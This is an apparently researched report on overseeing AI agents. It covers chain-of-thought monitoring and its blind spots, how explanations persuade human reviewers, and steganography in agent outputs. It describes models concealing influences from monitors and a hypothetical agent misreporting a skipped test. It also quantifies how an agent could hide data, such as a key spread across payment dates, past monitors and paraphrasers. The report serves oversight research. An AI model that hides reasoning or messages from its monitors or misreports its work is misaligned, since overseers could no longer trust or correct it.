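| Knowledge | A condition | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| Engineering | The right answer | 14.3% | 55.8% |
| Science | The right answer | 5.0% | 66.2% |
| Health | The right answer | 4.2% | 55.5% |
| Safety | The right answer | 4.1% | 28.5% |
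| Logic | The right answer | 1.1% | 73.2% |
| Average | | 35.9% | 72.2% |

Reading the reasoning text doubled the monitor's average score, but most of the gain came from the five tasks in which the clue was the right answer. A correct answer to a logic puzzle looks the same whether the model solved the puzzle or copied the user's guess. When the clue was a condition, the response usually showed that the clue had influenced the model. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the response averaged 74.7%, only slightly more than one that read the reasoning alone.

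The score does not penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get 100%. Some of the gap could therefore come from monitors flagging more readily when they have more to read. Guan and colleagues' score does penalise false alarms, and OpenAI's results on it show a gap in the same direction.

### Influences the text leaves out

In August 2026, Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested whether reasoning text mentions influences that nobody has told the model to hide. For example, a user choosing between flights might remark in passing that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. On everyday choices like this, such remarks changed the answer 31–53% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the reasoning text to a monitor, told it which remark to look for, and counted how often it detected the influence.

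In a second version of each task, the user told the model to act on the same detail and hide that it had done so. In a third, the detail was again only a passing remark, but the developer had told the model to focus on relevant factors such as price and convenience. For the multiple-choice questions, the detail was a pattern in the worked examples, where the right answer was always in the same position. The percentages are averages over seven models from 2025.

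| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Detail given without comment | Also told to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings, such as essay grades | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the other | Not tested |
| Choosing a code library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The monitor often did better when the models were told to hide something, because the models wrote about those instructions in their reasoning. Most earlier tests of monitoring used instructions or incentives of this kind, so they may overstate how much a monitor would catch in ordinary use. A model that hides something for its own reasons is a separate problem.

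As the last column shows, developers who write such instructions to reduce bias can end up mostly hiding it from the monitor. On everyday choices, the instruction barely reduced how often the models switched, but the monitor's catch rate fell from 16% to 5%.

Korbak and colleagues argue that an influence should be easier to detect if the model has to reason in writing to act on it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting a fact about an airline into a chain of linked facts. In a shortened example, Airline A flies under the licence of Meridian Air Group, Meridian hires Kestrel Services for ground handling, and Kestrel has paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The real chains had at least six links, scattered through the prompt. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the everyday choices that they could rewrite in this way, so the monitor still missed about half of the cases. The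 two strongest models needed chains of 15 links before they had to write out their reasoning. As models manage more steps without writing, fewer influences may show up in their written reasoning.

Some of the misses may occur because a model settles on an answer first and then writes plausible reasons for it, but this can't explain all of them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that two small models sometimes gave a hinted answer only when they could reason in text, and the monitor still missed some of these cases.

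A reviewer who sees only the final answer misses much more than one who also reads the reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined how open-weight models responded to misleading hints. When the reasoning text acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. The answer mentioned a hint that the reasoning left out in only 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither text mentioned it. Some companies release only a summary of the reasoning, which could remove further evidence. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's study, the monitor could read only summaries for the three Claude models.

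### Reasoning in vectors

Each layer of a model passes on its results as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The model turns a vector into a token only at the end of each step, and this discards most of the vector's detail. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers is 65,536 bits wide, compared with 16.6 bits for each token of the payment agent's memo. A model that passed vectors from one reasoning step to the next would have a channel almost 4,000 times as wide as text.

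A human reviewer would get almost no usable information from a model's internal vectors, because nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see why an agent skipped a test. Software may be able to find some patterns in them. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares an ideal monitor that reads only the text with one that also reads the vectors. The gap in their accuracy depends on how much information about the behaviour the vectors contain that the text does not. Since both monitors are ideal, the result does not show how much of that information a real program could extract.

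Looped models are a step towards reasoning in vectors, although they still write text. Before picking each token, a looped model sends the vectors from its last layer back through the same layers several times. If it has L layers and goes through them T times, its effective depth is

L × T.

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, for a depth of 192. Looping lets later layers send results back to earlier ones without writing them down, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning must appear in the text.

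Wang and colleagues increased the number of loops from four to eight to see whether the reasoning text became less informative. Under normal instructions, the average score for monitors reading the text changed little, from 72.2% to 71.9% for this model and from 71.0% to 68.8% for a smaller one. When the prompt told the smaller model to hide the clue, the monitors' score for it fell from 78% to 42% on logic, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering, with no comparable drop on the other five tasks. Shorter reasoning and worse answers did not explain the declines.

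The looped design did not make models harder to monitor in general. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model, averaged 81% under normal instructions, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66% and 77%. These models also differ in their training data and abilities, so the comparison is rough. The results for varying numbers of loops come from one family of small models and may not hold for much larger ones.

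Less is known about the strongest models. According to Davies and Bearman, researchers have built models that reason in vectors, but nobody has confirmed that a leading developer has released one. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports in September that Astra is a looped model. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning text interpretable. By November, OpenAI had not clearly confirmed the design.

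Astra can complete substantial tasks without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, Astra can complete half the time with no reasoning text. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is plausible. Before Astra, the same researchers' median forecast was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a mug by a window in its reasoning text, then correctly identified a historical official. The question needed more memory than reasoning, but a reviewer would have learned nothing from the text about how Astra reached the answer.

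OpenAI expects reasoning text to become harder to monitor. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that some design changes also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can also increase the model's control over what its reasoning text contains. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although Argon's reasoning text was still legible and informative.

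### Whether a person could use the text

Most of the monitors in these experiments are AI models, so the results do not show what a person would catch. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland used a version of GPT-5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical in practice too, with one advanced AI agent reviewing another's actions and reasoning text. A person might notice things that an AI monitor misses, such as a migration note that a colleague has since withdrawn, but may also read less carefully or find a weak justification convincing.

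Duzan and Cooper Stickland asked human readers to label 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and the readers' labels matched those verdicts 88% of the time. This suggests that people can recognise an influence in the text when they know what to look for, which a reviewer at work rarely would.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a measure designed around a human reader. It scores reasoning text from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who set the task could follow the text without help. Coverage measures whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer.

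For a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, a full calculation of the longest side in English, using Pythagoras' theorem, scores 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German, in reply to a question in English, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. An answer containing only the statement that the square root of 25 is 5 scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it leaves out where the 25 came from.

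Emmons and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score five models' correct answers to hard questions for legibility and coverage. The models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. The researchers had checked that Gemini's scores fell when they scrambled the text or removed steps, and that it scored a set of hand-made examples as expected. But they did not measure whether people could follow the models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend calibrating AI graders of legibility against human ratings.

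Neither score measures whether the text reflects what drove the answer, which Emmons and colleagues say needs separate tests. The honest and dishonest notes about the skipped test are equally easy to read, so they would get the same legibility score. Only a reviewer who opened the migration notes could discover the lie.

Legible text can also be very long. When Wang and colleagues gave Ouro-2.6B-Thinking logic puzzles with the answer included, it wrote an average of about 7,200 tokens (roughly 5,400 words) per puzzle. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 20 minutes to read the reasoning behind one answer.

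## How explanations persuade the people who check them

After spending 20 minutes reading an AI system's reasoning, a reviewer may be more willing to accept its answer but no better at judging whether the answer is right. Extra text can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can also just make them accept more of both. Researchers can't tell these effects apart if they report only how much people trust an AI or how often they accept its answers.

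### Two acceptance rates

Separating the two effects requires two numbers, the share of right answers that a reader accepts (r) and the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts (w). The catch rate is 1 − w, and the gap r − w measures how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones. The gap is zero for a reader who approves everything or decides by coin toss, and 100 percentage points for a reader who makes no mistakes.

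Accuracy, the share of all answers that the reader judges correctly, also depends on how often the AI is right. If a share π of its answers are right, then

accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − w).

Persuasive text can look useful because it raises a reviewer's accuracy, even when it lets more errors through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments would go to the wrong supplier. Without a memo from the agent, a reviewer approves 90% of the right payments and 60% of the wrong ones, so 87.5% of the decisions are correct. With a reassuring memo, the reviewer approves 98% of the right payments and 80% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 94.1%, but 40 wrong payments now go out instead of 30, and the gap between the two approval rates shrinks from 30 points to 18. Accuracy improves only because the memo makes the reviewer more lenient and most payments are right.

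Researchers can avoid this problem by making half the answers wrong. Accuracy is then 50% plus half the gap, so leniency alone can't raise it.

### Reasoning, summaries and arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this design. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to physics, chemistry and maths problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of extra text:

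- the model's full reasoning text
- a summary of that reasoning
- a one-sided explanation, arguing that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
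| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The paper also gives slightly different accuracy figures for some groups, such as 53.8% for the answer alone.

Overall, people accepted 57.3% of answers when they saw the answer alone, 64.5% with the reasoning text and 66.0% with a one-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for reasoning text. Reasoning text led people to accept many more right answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but of right answers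 by 13.6.

Two-sided explanations left overall acceptance at 57.3%, but people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The paper calls this the only format that improved both rates, although the summary also improved both by smaller amounts.

With groups this small, many of these differences could be due to chance. The paper's significance tests compare each of the other formats with the two-sided explanation, which makes twelve comparisons for accuracy and the two acceptance rates. Two of them pass the usual 5% threshold. People who saw the answer alone were less accurate (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). Neither result would pass a strict correction for twelve comparisons, which would require p to be below about 0.004.

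None of the tests compares the reasoning text with the answer alone. The reasoning text widened the gap by 14.8 points, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to +34 if every judgement is treated as independent. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that reasoning text misleads readers, and only weak evidence that it helps them.

Participants were poor judges of which text had helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. But another model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not show how the AI had reached its answer. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of the answers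 in that group were wrong.

Arguments against an answer can also be empty. In one of the paper's examples, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against it listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without finding one in the solution. Objections like these may make a reader doubt a correct judgement. Participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw its answer alone, but 61.5% of the time when they saw both sides. Few judgements fell into this category, so the drop may be due to chance.

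### Sources

A larger experiment separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes/no questions each and showed them replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. Participants counted as accepting Theta's answer if they gave the same answer themselves.

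| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs (the echidna does too). Theta's wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than its right ones.

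Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0 points, a significant difference (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this benefit, and people accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, nearly as many as when they saw the answer alone.

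Explanations also made people less curious. Participants could write down a question they would like to ask Theta next. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% wrote one, but only 27.6% did after a wrong answer with an explanation. In an oversight setting, a reviewer would often find the mistake by asking a follow-up question.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people are probably more likely to check. Even among those who opened a source, almost two thirds gave Theta's wrong answer.

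The links came from an AI search engine, and the researchers found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Anyone who read them carefully had a good chance of finding the error. An AI that invents its sources, or selects only pages that agree with it, would not give readers this chance. Some participants also said they found an answer more credible just because it had links, which would help such an AI persuade them.

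### The flaws readers notice

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Simple division shows that the share is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

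In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one case each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors. In some cases they deliberately introduced a flaw by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. The last column of the table counts people who missed the flaw and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust.

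| Flaw in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Readers who missed it and still relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

The 15.5% in the first row are false alarms. Readers reported errors 54 percentage points more often than that when there was a contradiction, 51 points more often when there was an invented detail, and only 24 points more often when a step was missing. Contradictions and invented details are on the page for readers to find, but to notice a missing step, readers have to know what should have been there.

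The experiment may understate how many people noticed the missing steps. Someone could see that the reasoning skips a step without calling this "a factual or logical error", or could think the step too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The result is still worrying because missing steps are common. The researchers found omissions in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning they examined from six AI models on cases like these.

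AI checkers had the same weakness, but better instructions helped. When asked in general terms to look for errors, a checker found 31% of the omissions. When the instructions described the types of error to look for, it found 79%, with the same rate of false alarms. Instructions that focused on omissions increased this to 90%, but the checker then wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues did not test whether such instructions would also help human readers. Blank fields on a form may prompt people similarly.

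However, a flaw in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of reasoning on school maths, 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning.

### Tone and length

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" to others. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the text was hesitant, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% when it was confident. The tone had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so asking them whether they trusted it would not have revealed that the confident tone was making them miss errors.

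A hesitant tone is informative only if the AI hesitates more when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with three models of that period in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They measured each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which users never see. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

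The researchers used the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Unlike the gap r − w, the AUC does not depend on how confident a reader has to be before accepting an answer. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information the models had about their own reliability.

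In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers had no explanation and were about nine words long. Others included a short explanation of about 24 to 34 words or a long one of 64 to 115. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling whether it was. The AUC was 0.57 for the nine-word answers and 0.54 for the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

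To estimate the effect of matching the opening phrase to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and their AUC improved for all three models. By this measure, a choice among three phrases, which carries at most 1.6 bits, helped readers more than a hundred words of reasons did.

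Although participants' doubt was better placed, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. A finance reviewer who doubts a payment is in a stronger position, because they can hold it and phone the supplier without knowing the correct bank account. The method also relies on software choosing the phrase from the model's internal probabilities, since a model that chooses the phrase itself can write "I am sure" every time.

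### Persuasion in conversation

Some interfaces let a reviewer question the AI before deciding, which allows the reviewer to probe a weak argument but also gives the AI more chances to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasion in experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to change their mind. Others read a 200-word message by the same model instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a shift of about ten points instead of seven in both cases.

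The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and these claims were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to make things up increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive.

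In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters, who had prepared for the topics and competed for cash prizes. The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by 92 seconds.

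| Persuader | Words per message | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | about 14 |
| AI with limits | 55 | just under 10 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 9.7 |

The limits on length and speed removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. They also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which supports the idea that the number of claims matters. Because the researchers applied both limits together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

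This is the most direct evidence that a narrower report channel reduces persuasion, but the effect was modest. The limits cut the length of each message by about four fifths but reduced the shift in opinion by less than a third. By the estimate used for the payment agent's memo, a 55-word message still carries about 220 bits, far more than the 27 bits that Christiano felt fairly safe with. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how persuasive an AI could be with only a few words or a fixed list of answers.

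Political opinions are not right or wrong the way a payment is, so neither study can report the two acceptance rates. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive. However, these readers had little reason to check anything, and a reviewer with access to the company's records would have an advantage over them.

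Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to protect someone approving payments, because the money leaves the account long before the effect wears off.

### Text that gives reviewers something to check

Three additions show some promise: sources, counter-arguments, and visible contradictions. Sources have the strongest support, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random and found that they lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones. The evidence for counter-arguments comes from small groups, and Kim and colleagues' evidence on contradictions comes from three questions. All three additions can give a reader a specific reason to reject an answer. A one-sided explanation gives reasons to accept the answer, and a model can usually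 write such an explanation whether the answer is right or wrong.

For the Halden Steel payment, a useful source would be the invoice, already open at the supplier's name and account number because most people won't follow a link. The payment software should fetch it so that the agent can't choose a document that better supports the payment. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest leaving out the agent's explanation, or at least showing the reviewer the invoice first, although none of these studies tested the order.

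A counter-argument would have to be specific to the payment to be worth reading. "The agent may have confused two suppliers" applies to every payment, so if it makes reviewers reject more, they will reject more correct payments as well as more wrong ones. An objection such as "The invoice names Halden Steel, but this account belongs to Halden Steel Services" applies only to a payment with that problem. A second model could write the objections, so that the agent does not have to argue against its own work. Developers would still need to measure how often reviewers accept correct payments and how often they accept wrong ones, because a model trained to convince its evaluators could learn to write objections that are easy to dismiss.

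An interface can make some contradictions more likely to appear when an AI is wrong, though designers can't rely on every error to produce one. If the agent has to copy the supplier's name from the invoice and the payment software adds the account holder's name from the supplier list, the screen will show any mismatch between the two.

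## Information hidden inside permitted outputs

A payment record can match its invoice, pass every check and still carry a hidden message for someone other than the reviewer. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking output is called steganography. Unlike an encrypted memo, a steganographic one doesn't show the reviewer that it contains something they can't read. An agent could use steganography to send company data to an outsider, or to leave another copy of itself notes that a monitor would read as routine.

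### Two prisoners and a warden

The standard description of the problem comes from Gustavus Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories. In it, two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, so they need to hide their plans in letters that look innocent to him.

According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons posed the puzzle in 1983 to interest academics in a real problem that was then secret. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to make sure the other's equipment could not secretly send any other information.

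Even a very narrow report can leave room for hidden information. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons considers a message with some open bits and r further bits that prove it is genuine. The sender and a chosen receiver can turn ℓ of those r bits into a hidden channel, as long as ℓ is less than r. The open message stays the same, and only the protection against forgery drops, to r − ℓ bits. With 20 such bits, a forger would succeed about once in a million attempts, but if the sender uses ten of them to hide information, that rises to about once in a thousand.

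Christian Cachin later described the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Cachin measures how easily the warden can tell the two senders apart by the relative entropy,

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

If D is zero, both senders are equally likely to write any given message, and no test can tell them apart. Suppose an innocent prisoner picks the first of two equally polite closings 90% of the time, while one hiding information picks each half the time. D is then 0.53 bits per letter. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the guilty ones, or 69% after one letter. After ten independent letters, D is 5.3 bits and this minimum falls to 2.5%.

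The test requires the warden to know how innocent senders write. Anwar and colleagues point out that this makes the test circular for a language model's reasoning text, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which ones hide something. Normal reasoning text also varies a great deal between models. For some kinds of message, there are methods that bring D to exactly zero. When detection is this unreliable, a designer can instead limit how much information can be hidden.

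### How much room an output leaves

Let X be the agent's whole output and M the visible meaning that the reviewer checks. If the agent has to leave M as it is, a hidden message can use only the uncertainty about X that remains once M is known:

hidden capacity ≤ H(X | M) = H(X) − H(M).

If k different outputs would express the same meaning, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits of hidden information. Anderson and Petitcolas derive the same bound from data compression. Lossless compression keeps every detail of a message, while lossy compression can keep just one version of each set of equivalent messages. The difference between the two compressed sizes is the most information that could be hidden. Anderson and Petitcolas stress that this is only an upper bound and does not show how much a sender could hide without the warden noticing.

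Suppose a form has ten fields, and an honest agent could equally well enter any of four values in each. There are 4¹⁰ ways to complete the form, or about a million, so an agent can hide up to 20 bits in its choices. If the inputs fully determine a field's value, the agent has no choice there in which to hide information. It could still enter a wrong value, but that changes the form's visible meaning, and software that has the inputs can catch it.

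The payment agent's record is 55 bits wide, but the company's documents determine the supplier, invoice number, amount, currency and purchase-order match, so the agent can choose only the payment date. If any of the next 90 days is acceptable, the agent can hide about 6.5 bits in each date, enough to carry a 128-bit encryption key over 20 payments. If the company always pays on the due date, the agent can hide nothing in the record, although it could still hide one bit in a single yes/no field where either answer would be honest.

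A form is therefore not automatically safer than prose. A sentence that software assembles from a template leaves no more room than the values in it, while a form full of judgement calls can leave a lot. Three changes reduce the freedom in either:

- **Fixed ordering.** An agent that may list ten flagged payments in any order has 10! possible orders, or 21.8 bits. Sorting them by invoice number leaves none.
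- **Rounding.** If any estimate between €40,000 and €50,000 is defensible, an answer in cents leaves 19.9 bits. Rounded to the nearest thousand, it leaves 3.5.
- **Rewriting.** A second writer can replace the agent's choice of words with its own.

All three can also destroy evidence. If the agent puts the most suspicious payment first, sorting by invoice number removes that warning along with any hidden message. Rounding works for an estimate, but a reviewer comparing a payment with an invoice needs the exact amount.

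Wartime and postal censors used similar methods. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish a passive warden, who only watches for hidden messages, from an active one, who alters letters to destroy them. They cite a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. An active warden can block the hidden channel completely if he understands the communication as well as the prisoners do and can cleanly separate its content from the details that can vary without changing that content.

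Whenever a sender can vary a message without changing its meaning, the warden can too. This helps explain why having more ways to say the same thing does not always favour the sender. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) models hiding as a game in which the sender tries to maximise the hidden capacity and an attacker, in the warden's role, tries to minimise it. Treating many wordings as one meaning brings both gains and losses, and the resulting capacity is not guaranteed to exceed the classical capacity.

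### Rewriting as a defence

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested how well a language model could play the active warden. To show why a model might benefit from hidden text, they first trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to hide an intermediate result in its answer and use it to work out which political opinion the user would like to hear. The model matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that had to answer without any intermediate step. In two of six training runs, however, it failed to use this method accurately.

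To test the defence, they built programs that answered a question while hiding a random string of n bits. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. If f is the share of strings that it recovers perfectly, the estimated capacity in bits is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For a four-bit string, guessing succeeds one time in sixteen and gives a capacity of zero. Recovering half the strings gives about one bit, and recovering all of them gives four. The formula assumes that a string is either intact or completely scrambled, so it somewhat underestimates the true capacity.

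Several of the methods hid multiple bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut this to under two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, the payment agent's 300-word memo could hide about five bits, and hiding a 128-bit key would take around 7,000 words. Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of answers to maths problems, but it lowered measured performance on more varied requests by 8%.

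The paraphraser must be too weak to read the hidden message and pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt recognised that a weak model may be unable to replace an unusual example with an equally good one, or to tell whether two steps in a program can safely be swapped. They suggested penalising answers that are needlessly hard to paraphrase. They also warned that if the gap in ability between the two models is large, the defence could lower the quality of answers too much, and that more capable models might find better ways to hide information than the ones they had built.

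Later results were less encouraging. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) used the same capacity formula and estimated that about 14 bits per kilobyte survived paraphrasing, down from about 39. At that rate, a key would fit into roughly 1,500 words. The same family of models did the hiding, paraphrasing and decoding, so the figure may not hold for other combinations.

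Anwar and colleagues tested which kinds of hidden information a paraphraser removes. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in ways that revealed which of two groups the applicant belonged to. It used six methods, two based on format, two on wording and two on meaning. Without paraphrasing, a decoder identified the group every time with all six, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. They then tried a mild paraphraser, with instructions adapted from earlier research at Anthropic, and a more aggressive one told to disrupt any hidden channel.

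| Where the information was | Decoder accuracy after mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild version fully removed only one of the six. Neither version did much against information carried by the meaning, such as whether a summary interpreted the applicant's education favourably or unfavourably, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning and therefore the signal. The capacity bound does not cover this case, because it assumes the visible meaning is fixed, and here the agent chooses it. Fixed fields that software fills in from the application would help more, because they leave the agent nothing to interpret.

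Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content of 12–24% of the summaries, depending on the method of hiding. One rewrite relabeled an annual expense figure as monthly, a twelvefold error. Another changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half". On 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them, a model reading the rewritten text rejected 59% of the applications that it should have rejected, down from 67%. The vaguer text had lost details that counted against an applicant, such as high expenses. A reviewer who saw only the rewritten version would have had worse evidence even if the agent was honest.

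These failures matter for a test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. The company collects reasoning text from a trained model, paraphrases it, and trains one copy of the original base model on the unparaphrased text and another on the paraphrase. If both copies do equally well, the model probably did not depend on hidden content. Anwar and colleagues object that both copies would do equally well if the paraphraser had left the hidden content in place. The base model might also fail to learn the hidden code from the examples.

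### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a message helps its readers do. They reason that hidden information serves a purpose, so a hidden message should help its intended receiver do something and should be less useful to a reader who does not know the code. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code.

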